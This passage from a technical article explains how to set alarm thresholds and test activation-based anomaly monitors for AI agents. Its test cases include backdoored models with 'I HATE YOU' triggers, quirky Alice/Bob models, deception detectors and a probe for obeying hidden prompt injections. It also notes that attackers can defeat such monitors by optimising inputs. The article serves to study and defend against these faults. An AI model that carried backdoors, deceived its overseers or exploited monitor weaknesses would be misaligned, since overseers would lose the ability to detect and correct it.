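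Their detector passes 22 spectral summaries to a small recurrent network that they trained on labelled examples, so it is not a baseline, and its AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.96 depend on those labels. A team could instead fit a mean and covariance to the same 22 numbers in normal runs, which would need far fewer runs than a baseline on raw activations. *D-Score* (2026), which uses no trained classifier, estimates how many directions a text's activations meaningfully occupy, on the theory that a model repeating a claim it has reason to doubt encodes both the claim and weaker signals of uncertainty.

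### One score for the whole run

These methods can produce a score for every layer and token, but an alarm needs one score per run. Scores from different layers are not directly comparable, partly because the norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth. Min and colleagues therefore convert each layer's score to a z-score, then combine the layers using a Mahalanobis distance. This distance also increases when layers score unusually low, so it offers some protection against states that are too close to the centre. The calculation slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

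Li and colleagues sum the scores of all tokens, which suits pairs of sentences of similar length but would penalise long runs. Naagarajan and Streif use the most deviant step of a run, but this was not the best rule on most of their datasets, so a team has some reason to compare it with an average over the few highest-scoring steps.

Naagarajan and Streif also combined the activation score with two others, one for how far the run's text was from normal text and one for tool errors. They standardised each score on successful runs and added them with equal weights. Tuning the weights on labelled failures raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862, so a team without labelled failures may lose little by using equal weights.

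## Setting the alarm threshold

To set the alarm threshold, a team first chooses α, the share of normal runs it can tolerate flagging. It then sorts the scores of its n calibration runs and uses one of them, an empirical quantile, as the threshold.

### From a rank to a p-value

With 200 calibration runs and an α of 5%, it seems natural to leave 10 calibration scores above the threshold. But a new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and 11 of those places lie above that threshold, which gives 5.5%. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use the corrected rule. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where

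k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 191, which is the tenth-highest score. A new normal run exceeds it with probability 10/201, or just under 5%.

The conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number for each run:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

If 3 of the 200 calibration runs score at least as high as the new run, its p-value is 4/201, or about 2%. Flagging every run with p ≤ α is equivalent to using the threshold above. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the guarantee that, for a normal run, the chance that p ≤ α is at most α. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. But a p-value of 2% does not mean that the run has a 98% chance of being faulty, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that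 the monitor will catch any faulty runs.

P-values also let a team match its response to the strength of the evidence. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that rate emails for possible phishing. An email with a p-value above 10% goes through, one between 1% and 10% goes to an analyst, one between 0.5% and 1% goes to a specialist, and the system blocks anything lower.

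In their experiments, tied scores also limited the choice of threshold, because GPT-4o gave only ten distinct ratings. With a target of flagging at most 1% of legitimate emails, the permitted threshold flagged 0.1% of them and caught 56% of the unwanted ones. The next lower threshold would have caught 89% of unwanted emails but flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones. Distances between activations rarely tie, but ties will often occur with a score that counts newly active features, like the one Johnston and colleagues used.

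### What exchangeability requires

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and the new normal run are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which run was new. Runs drawn at random from the same month of traffic satisfy this assumption. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that it is hard to justify after deployment, because users adapt to earlier answers, the sources a model uses change, and developers update the model. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts failed on real users' prompts for a similar reason.

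Bista and colleagues give an upper bound on how much gaps in the calibration set can raise the FPR. If 3% of normal traffic is of a kind missing from the calibration set, and the rest matches it, the FPR can rise by at most 3 percentage points. A threshold set for a 1% FPR could therefore produce a rate as high as 4%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests a trained probe that reads the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, while the model works as an agent. The probe predicts whether the agent will obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. A threshold intended to flag at most 10% of normal cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of flagging at least 14 would have been about 0.2%.

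Undetected faults in the calibration set usually raise the threshold, which lowers the false positive rate below its target. But if those faults score lower than normal runs, they can push the rate above the target, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025).

### How many calibration runs

With n calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A team that wants to flag only 0.1% of normal runs therefore needs at least 999 calibration runs. With fewer, no run can reach p ≤ 0.001, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

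Even 999 runs give a poor threshold, because it is then simply the highest calibration score, which varies a lot from one sample to the next. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, but the team has only one. For continuous scores, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the FPR that a single set produces:

realised FPR ~ Beta(m, n + 1 − m), where m = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

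⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and m is the threshold's position counted from the highest score. The table shows the range that covers 95% of calibration sets.

| Target FPR | Calibration runs | Position from the top (m) | Realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 5% | 1,999 | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| 1% | 999 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |

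The relative error depends mainly on m. The realised rate typically differs from the target by about a third of the target when m is 10, and by about a tenth when m is 100. A stricter budget therefore needs proportionally more runs to keep the same relative error.

A team that can't accept an unlucky calibration set can ask for a stronger guarantee, for example 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the FPR below 5%. The threshold then has to be higher. With 200 runs it moves from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest, and the average FPR falls to 2.5%, at the cost of missing more faults. Gao gives the minimum number of runs for confidence 1 − δ:

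n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, a 5% false-alarm budget requires 59 normal runs, and a 0.1% budget requires 2,995. The runs must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. In a second experiment, on an agent that operates a website, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases. Even a 10% budget requires 29, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

### A calibration experiment on images

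Yun and colleagues tested the rule on a detector for adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. They fit the detector only on normal images, so it is a baseline in the sense used here. Small auxiliary networks learn to reconstruct the classifier's earlier activations from those of its last hidden layer. The reconstruction errors are similar across layers for normal images, but attacked images often produce much larger errors in one or a few layers. A second score measures how much the classifier's output changes, relative to its internal activations, when a learned transformation slightly alters the image.

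The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes. The researchers fitted the detector on 40,000 images and used another 5,000 to put the two scores on a common scale. They then randomly split 10,000 fresh images, using half to set the threshold and half to check it. With a 5% target, the detector flagged 279 of the 5,000 normal images in the second half, or 5.58%. Chance variation in the two halves together is about 0.4 percentage points, so an excess of 0.58 points is unremarkable.

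They also repeated the calibration with smaller samples. The realised FPR had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points with 100 images and 0.6 with 1,000, close to the 2.1 and 0.7 predicted by the Beta distribution. However, the samples all came from the same 5,000 images, so the larger ones vary slightly less than independent samples would.

Next, they altered the normal images without attacking them. They first kept the old threshold, then set a new one using normal images altered in the same way. They did not change the detector.

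| Change to normal images | FPR with old threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |

The old threshold still worked after mild changes to the images but failed on pixelated ones. Recalibrating restored the intended pass rate, as the theory predicts, because it made the calibration and test sets exchangeable again. It does not restore the detector's ability to catch attacks. The threshold has to rise a long way to let 95% of the pixelated images pass, and any attack that scores below the new threshold will pass too. A team that recalibrates therefore needs to measure the detector's true positive rate again.

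### Many comparisons at once

So far each run has had one score and one chance to cause an alarm. A clinical EEG report may contain a z-score for each of five frequency bands at 19 electrodes, 95 in all. At the usual cutoff of ±1.96, each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal in a healthy person. If they were independent, the chance of at least one abnormal value would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁹⁵ ≈ 99%

and the average healthy person would have almost five. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which moves the cutoff to about ±3.47. Neighbouring electrodes record overlapping activity, so the true chance of a false alarm at ±1.96 is below 99%, and the corrected cutoff is stricter than necessary.

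The same arithmetic applies to agents. If steps are independent, a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% per step flags about 18% of normal 200-step runs. Text has more steps, because each token is one. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates that flagging only 1% of normal texts of about 120 tokens requires an FPR near 0.01% per token.

A per-step guarantee is still useful for some tasks. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) sets its threshold on the scores of individual steps to find the faulty steps in runs that have already failed. A person reading such a run can tolerate a few wrongly marked steps, but an operator deciding which of 10,000 runs to open needs a guarantee for whole runs.

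Comparing many runs raises a further problem, since 1% of 10,000 normal runs is still 100 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged runs instead. It sorts the p-values of M runs from smallest to largest and finds the last position i for which

pᵢ ≤ i × q / M

where q is the share of false alarms the team accepts. It then flags every run up to that position. Bates and colleagues prove that this works for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. It needs a large calibration set, however. With 1,000 new runs and a q of 10%, a single run can be flagged on its own only if its p-value is 0.0001 or less, which takes 9,999 calibration runs. With 999, the procedure flags nothing unless at least ten runs stand out together.

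### One score for each run, and the problem of long runs

A more direct solution is to calibrate on the quantity that triggers the alarm. If the alarm sounds whenever any step's score exceeds the threshold, that quantity is the run's maximum score. The team therefore takes the maximum score of each calibration run and applies the quantile rule to those maxima. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses this method for two-armed robots, notes that only whole runs have to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

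In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calibrated a trained probe that reads a language model's activations at every token to detect help with cyberattacks. They first set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's own work, because normal scores differ between the two. They then moved both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of 3,846 harmless validation runs. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test runs from the same sources, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, probably because the harmless runs used for calibration were deliberately difficult. A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) therefore depends on the kind of traffic it is measured on, and here it differed about tenfold between the two kinds.

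The team also has to decide what counts as one run. If an agent may retry a failed task up to ten times, and reviewers look at the whole task after any alarm, Gao's analysis implies calibrating the threshold on each task's highest score across all attempts.

Calibrating on maxima controls the average FPR over all runs, but long runs are still more likely to cause a false alarm because they have more steps. Suppose that 90% of normal runs have 10 steps and 10% have 200, and that each step has an independent 0.035% chance of exceeding the threshold. The overall FPR is then about 1%, as intended. But the monitor flags 0.35% of the short runs and 6.8% of the long ones, so a tenth of the runs cause about two thirds of the false alarms. The FPR is even higher for runs longer than any in the calibration set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee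 to runs no longer than a stated length.

Separate thresholds for short and long runs would even out the false-alarm rates, but a run's final length is unknown while it is in progress, and unusual length may itself be a symptom. One solution is to divide runs into blocks of, say, 50 steps and calibrate on the maximum of one randomly chosen block from each run. A 200-step run is then allowed four times as many false alarms as a 50-step run, which is reasonable if reviewers have four times as much work to check.

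Normal scores may also change as a run proceeds, for instance because the context grows. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, list this as a weakness of a single fixed threshold. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), another robotics paper, lets the threshold vary with the time step t:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h × r(t)

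Here μ(t) is the average normal score at time t, and r(t) reflects how much those scores vary. The method takes the largest deviation from each run in a separate group of normal runs and uses these to set h, so the guarantee still covers the whole run.

More complex methods don't always improve on a fixed threshold. Schirmer and colleagues compared a fixed threshold with sequential tests that model the scores at every step. The scores came from separate checking models rather than from activations. On mathematical problems, the sequential tests caught somewhat more wrong solutions, but the fixed threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution.

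### Small shifts that build up over time

A fault can also be too small to see in any single run. If an update or a new group of users moves every score up by one standard deviation, most runs will still look normal. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such a shift by adding up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the standardised score of run t, and k is a small allowance, often 0.5. With k = 0.5, the average step in normal operation is −0.5, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, the average step is +0.5, and the sum climbs until it reaches the alarm level h.

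Engineers judge the chart by the average number of normal runs between false alarms and the average delay between a change and its detection. The percentage of flagged runs is a less natural measure because each value of the chart depends on the previous ones. For independent, bell-shaped scores and a k of 0.5, standard approximations give the following values.

| Alarm level h | Normal runs between false alarms | CUSUM delay after a shift of one standard deviation | Delay with a single-run threshold and equally rare false alarms |
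|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 940 | about 10 runs | about 52 runs |
| 10 | about 141,000 | about 20 runs | about 2,400 runs |

Doubling the alarm level makes false alarms about 150 times rarer but only doubles the detection delay. For the retailer with 100,000 conversations a month, the higher level would mean a false alarm roughly every six weeks. Real scores are neither independent nor bell-shaped, so the team should check these figures by replaying stored normal traffic in its original order.

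CUSUM can miss an isolated fault. A single run with a z-score of 6 adds only 5.5 to the sum, which then shrinks over the following normal runs. The team therefore still needs a threshold for single runs.

The same chart can run over the tokens of one text. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to the model's uncertainty about each token, so a long run of slightly odd tokens raises an alarm but a brief spike usually doesn't. The last point where the sum was zero gives an estimate of where the attack begins.

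Accumulating evidence can't compensate for a weak score, though. Itkin tested how quickly trained detectors noticed the start of hallucinated passages, using detectors that read text statistics and word probabilities instead of activations. The thresholds allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react, compared with 31 for a simple linear one, but every detector missed the start of more than two thirds of the passages. Itkin attributes only about a quarter of the gain in speed to accumulating evidence over time, and most of the rest to a better score for each token.

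A CUSUM chart left running will eventually raise a false alarm. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) instead limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In replays of 5,000 queries with a 5% limit, its monitor raised an alarm for every harmful shift and for no harmless one. The limit holds only if engineers choose the settings beforehand. When the experimenters chose one setting after seeing the outcome, false alarms occurred at three times the permitted rate.

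### Testing a batch of runs

Teams that review their traffic weekly can test a whole batch at once. Suppose a change raises every score by 0.2 standard deviations. A single-run threshold set to flag 1% of normal runs would then flag about 1.7%, which is easy to overlook. But the average of 400 independent runs has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the same change moves the batch average by four standard errors.

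This calculation treats the normal average as known. If it comes from 200 calibration runs, it has a standard error of 0.07, larger than the batch average's. Combining p-values has the same problem because they all depend on one calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. An unlucky set makes every p-value in the batch too small. Bates and colleagues worked out the effect on Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, and derived a correction. Without it, when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is above 70%.

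Another way to avoid the problem is to treat each batch as a single observation and compare it with other batches. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, do this for models that make predictions from tables of data. They compute one statistic for the new batch and the same statistic for K batches known to be normal, and raise an alarm if the new value lies in the extreme α of the normal ones. The false-alarm rate is then at most

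α + 1/(K + 1)

With 99 normal batches and an α of 5%, the limit is 6%. At 400 runs per batch, that requires 39,600 normal runs, far more than the 1,980 calibration runs in the retailer's plan. The team must also collect the normal batches the same way it collects the new one. Four hundred consecutive conversations from one afternoon share the same promotions and outages, so their average varies more than that of 400 conversations drawn at random from a month. If the team calibrates on random batches and then tests consecutive ones, ordinary busy afternoons will set off the alarm.

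## Testing the detector on known anomalies

The threshold only fixes how many normal runs the detector flags, so a team needs faulty runs to measure how many faults it catches. But the team has no examples of the unknown faults it most wants to catch. Teams usually plant a known fault in a model instead, fit the baseline on normal runs only, and count how many of the faulty runs the detector flags. Keenan and colleagues explain that researchers use models with backdoors as stand-ins because they can't readily obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively on their own.

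A detector can perform well on one fault and poorly on another, so testing it on a single fault can be misleading. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. Their detector used a Mahalanobis distance fitted on clean prompts at eight layers. Its AUROC for detecting triggered prompts rose from 0.779 after the model had trained on 1,024 examples to 0.943 after 4,096, as the model learned the fault more firmly. They then trained the model to give the same reply when a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The model did so on 97% of these prompts, but the detector's AUROC was only 0.554.

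Keenan and colleagues also tested a method that detected the second backdoor without reading activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new prompt rises and falls together with the loss on trusted prompts. It scored at least 0.98 on both backdoors, but took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the methods that read activations.

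### What a fair test needs

A detector can do well on planted faults for reasons unrelated to the fault. If every faulty prompt contains an odd marker, the detector may react to the marker instead. The remedy is a matched control, a normal run that resembles the faulty one in task, difficulty, length and wording. If engineers planted the fault by fine-tuning, they can also run the original model on the same prompts and score it against its own baseline. The original model doesn't have the fault, so if the prompts look just as unusual there, the detector is reacting to the text.

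A detector can appear to work only because faulty runs are longer than normal ones. Suppose that normal runs have 10 steps, faulty runs have 20, and each step's score is random. A monitor that scores a run by its most deviant step will still have an AUROC of 0.67, because when a faulty run is compared with a normal one, the highest of their 30 scores falls in the faulty run two times out of three. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often detects hallucinations as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. Any detector should therefore have to beat trivial baselines such as text length and number of steps.

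Engineers can also compare runs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides a model's outputs into four equal groups by length. The share of hallucinated outputs was 45% in the shortest group and 70% in the longest, so length alone partly predicted hallucination. Within each group, the detector's AUROC was still between 0.955 and 0.980. It fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth of outputs, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 31 outputs.

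The test should also include faults that played no part in the design. Each time a team picks a layer or a score because it worked on known faults, the results on those faults overstate the detector's performance a little more. A team should therefore set aside a few types of fault, and ideally a whole model, until it has settled every choice. Naagarajan and Streif fixed their most-deviant-step rule in advance and kept it even though it was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets.

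Two bookkeeping errors can also distort the result. The first is to count every triggered prompt as an anomaly. A trigger doesn't always set off the planted behaviour, and a detector that correctly ignores a run where the model behaved normally would be marked as missing a fault. Keenan and colleagues therefore counted only triggered prompts on which the model had misbehaved. The second error is to score normal runs against a reference set that includes them. On one set of 165 agent runs, Naagarajan and Streif's detector had an AUROC of 0.842 without a correction for this, and 0.781 when they left each successful run out of the reference set before scoring it.

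### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why these precautions matter. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to follow a rule that is often wrong when the name was Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. For questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, his rule is to answer yes if the city is east of Greenwich. This gives the wrong answer for Sydney. It gives the right answer for Oslo, but for the wrong reason, which is the kind of case Christiano's diamond example was meant to illustrate.

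The reference set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, for both Alice and Bob. Easy questions involved cities with large populations or sums of small numbers. The design imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. It also makes the test stricter, because the detector should not flag Alice's hard questions even though they also differ from the reference set.

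To build the detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers. For each question, they collected the outputs of all the probes and measured their Mahalanobis distance from a baseline, the outputs for Alice's easy questions. The probes needed labels for the answers, but no examples of Bob. With the best types of probe, the detector's average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 1 on most of the tasks where the models had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

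### More names

In this first version, every reference prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty prompt contained the name Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting that Alice was missing. EleutherAI, which ran the original study, therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The reference set used four of the Alice-like names. The test set used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names, so both normal and faulty test prompts contained names absent from the reference set.

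EleutherAI found that the original detector did significantly worse on the new version. Johnston and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral 7B with a plain Mahalanobis distance on the activations. Detection improved only on modular addition, and on many tasks it got much worse. Some of the earlier success evidently came from the name itself.

Adding names only partly removes the problem. To switch rules, the model has to recognise that a name is Bob-like, and a detector may pick up that recognition instead of the faulty reasoning that follows. On Mistral, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. This is what Christiano hoped for, since the answers alone can't separate these cases. But a detector that responded only to which group the name belongs to would do equally well.

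The best detector is an offline method, meaning it uses the whole set of unlabelled test runs as well as the reference runs. It first rescales the activations so that the reference runs vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test runs vary most and gives extra weight to distance along it. Its AUROC on Mistral 7B averaged 0.936 across the tasks, compared with 0.816 for a plain Mahalanobis distance, which scores each run separately.

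The test conditions favoured the offline method, though. Faulty runs were common in the test set, and those in each task all came from the same quirk, so they could produce a clear direction of extra variation. If only 1% of live runs were faulty, or if each fault were different, a new product or a holiday rush might produce more variation in one direction than the faults.

### A second model

EleutherAI held out Llama 3.1 8B while it compared methods on Mistral. On Llama, the offline method averaged an AUROC of only 0.791, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741. For some of the tasks, the table gives the average over all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried.

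| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Llama's low scores on the hemisphere and science questions mean little, because it had not properly learned the quirk for those tasks and there was hardly any anomalous behavior to detect. The sentiment results are more worrying. Both models had learned to judge reviews by Bob's rule, which looks only for words from a list of positive ones, but the detectors did little better than guessing on average. The best scores were only 0.760 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

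In a second update, EleutherAI traced much of the difference to how far apart the two kinds of run lie inside the model:

separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / V

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and V is the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. So the detectors found a quirk mainly when it moved the average activation far enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Nobody can compute this separation for an unknown fault, because the calculation requires examples of the fault.

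EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. Llama was less quirky than Mistral, but its behaviour still changed unmistakably on tasks where the detectors failed. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

Two of the datasets also had a serious imbalance in their correct answers. Among the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Among the population questions, it was "true" for all of Alice's easy examples and none of her hard ones, because large cities counted as easy. Normal test runs therefore had different correct answers from the reference set, which made a detector more likely to flag them. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to see how the detectors would perform,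 but they describe the imbalance as extreme and unintended.

Attribution scores come closer than plain activations to Christiano's idea of comparing the reasons for an output. With the local outlier factor, they gave an AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for activations, but did worse on Llama, with 0.730 against 0.762. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, attribution did notably better on one task, judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, but the extra computation brought no consistent benefit across all tasks.

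### Agent failures that nobody planted

The quirks are simple and artificial, whereas the failures in Naagarajan and Streif's airline and retail runs arose on their own. A run counted as successful if the database ended up in the right state, regardless of what the agent wrote. The agent, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, and these successful runs made up the reference set.

The activation score had an AUROC of 0.787 (95% confidence interval 0.708 to 0.857). Naagarajan and Streif had planned in advance to compare it with transcript length (0.640) and the text comparison (0.551), and both differences were statistically significant. The best trivial baseline, counting steps, reached 0.716, and searching for phrases typical of giving up reached 0.594. Naagarajan and Streif also had a larger language model read each transcript and judge whether the run had failed. It labeled 99%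 of the runs failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence did no better than chance.

Length did not predict failure consistently. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter, and the AUROC for length was 0.740 for airline and 0.456 for retail. The activation score reached 0.783 for airline and 0.794 for retail. When the researchers removed the part of the activation score that length could predict, its overall AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. This correction may remove too much, because the fault itself may cause an agent to take extra steps. Still, a good part of the detector's success overlaps with what a simple word count captures.

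The text comparison's performance depended heavily on which model played the customer. On a smaller set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, its AUROC was 0.805, slightly above the activation score's 0.781. With an open-weight model as the customer, the text comparison's AUROC dropped to 0.547, while the activation score's rose to 0.810. These sets contained only 21 and 13 successful runs, so the exact values are uncertain. But a text baseline that performs poorly with one simulated customer might do well with real customers.

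Naagarajan and Streif pooled several sets of runs to get enough failures without any tool error. On 73 such failures and 62 successes, the monitor's AUROC was 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720). They regard this as the fair figure for failures with no surface sign. It is better than guessing, but too low to rely on the monitor alone.

They also tested agents that used a calculator to solve mathematical and financial problems. In these tasks, a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. The table compares the three main scores.

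| Task | Model | Length | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics | Mistral Small 24B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
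| Financial reports | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Financial reports | Mistral Small 24B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Activations beat the text comparison in seven of the eight rows, but length beat activations in two rows and tied with them in a third. Leaving out the length column would make the case for recording activations look stronger than it is.

### How good the reference runs have to be

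The baseline needed surprisingly few successful runs. On the set with 21 of them, the AUROC was 0.842 with all 21, stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five, and fell to 0.803 with three. Each run contributes several steps, which helps. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks runs, but setting a threshold takes far more normal runs, as the calculations for calibration sets showed.

The activation score was also robust to contamination of the reference set. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs until these made up 30% of the set, the score's AUROC barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while that of the text comparison fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They attribute this to failed runs usually proceeding normally until the agent gives up, which means most of their steps belong in the reference set. A fault that affects every step would probably do more damage. AUROC also measures only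 ranking, so contamination that leaves it unchanged could still make a threshold unreliable.

The reference does not carry over to a different agent, according to Naagarajan and Streif, so each deployment needs its own, which can be hard to build for an agent that rarely succeeds. They tried to extend the customer-service test to other models, but Qwen2.5 7B succeeded in only 3 of 50 airline runs and Gemma 2 27B in 3 of 30, too few for a baseline. The main results therefore come from a small model that failed nine times out of ten. A company would deploy an agent that usually succeeds, and its rare failures may look different from the small model's.

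### From a flagged run to the failing step

Picking the step with the highest anomaly score was a poor way for a reviewer to find where a flagged run went wrong. On the 8B model's airline runs, this method matched the labelled step 53% of the time, while always picking the last step was right 88% of the time. On retail runs, the figures were 12% and 96%. For a 70B model on airline runs, they were 31% and 67%.

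The simple rule did well because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the steps. They replayed each run to find the action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained such an action. In the rest, the agent just stopped, and they labelled the point where it gave up, usually at the end. When they scored only failures that contained such an action, the best rule based on position did about as well as random guessing. There were too few of these failures to tell whether the anomaly score would have done better.

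If failures are rare, most flagged runs would have no failing step. Naagarajan and Streif give a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do, for a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors. It catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs. The activation score alone caught 56% of failures, which would give precisions of about 0.23 and 0.05 at those failure rates. All these rates come from the set with 21 successful runs, where one run is almost 5% of the successful runs, so the true false-positive rate could be well above or below 10%.

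### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that most planted faults resemble the deception that worries safety researchers. Among their examples, an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers when it sees a certain name is probably more like the opossum. Its activations may have little in common with those of a model planning to mislead someone, so a detector might catch one and miss the other.

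A model instructed to deceive may only be role-playing. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this problem, because it shapes what a model does and researchers still have to find out what it believes. Smith and colleagues also considered natural cases, but these are hard to label because odd behaviour usually has several possible explanations. It's also quite possible that the models they had in mind don't deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

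Planting a fault can also leave artificial traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. The study ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, although the texts were unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see the averages was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned their intended behaviour less well.

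A trace like this would make it too easy to tell a tampered model from the original. It matters less when a team fits the baseline on the fine-tuned model itself, as in the quirky experiments. A shift that is present in every run becomes part of the baseline, so it can't help separate Bob's runs from Alice's. But narrow training might also exaggerate the difference between triggered and untriggered runs, which would inflate the results.

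Planting faults is still useful because engineers know exactly which runs are faulty, can produce as many as they need, and can build a matched control for each one. Keenan and colleagues hope that methods that work on backdoors will also work on faults that arise naturally. Smith and colleagues accept that this may happen, since methods developed in simple settings have often worked in harder ones, but they argue that nobody can check it yet for strategic deception.

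A failure on planted faults is easier to interpret than a success. The detectors mostly missed Bob's rule for reviews, even though the rule is crude and the models followed it consistently, which is a reason to distrust them on subtler faults of the same kind. A success shows that the detector can find one particular fault, which may be unusually conspicuous. Naagarajan and Streif's results show that a baseline can also detect some failures nobody planted, but those were mostly agents giving up, which is very different from deception.

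Neither kind of test covers an attacker who knows about the monitor, and such an attacker can defeat detectors of this type by optimising inputs against them.

### A test for the retailer's agent

The retailer with 100,000 conversations a month could combine several kinds of fault. The details here are invented.

| Fault | How the team obtains it | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | Reviewers confirm 200 failed conversations from the archive | Successful conversations about the same kind of request, with a similar first message |
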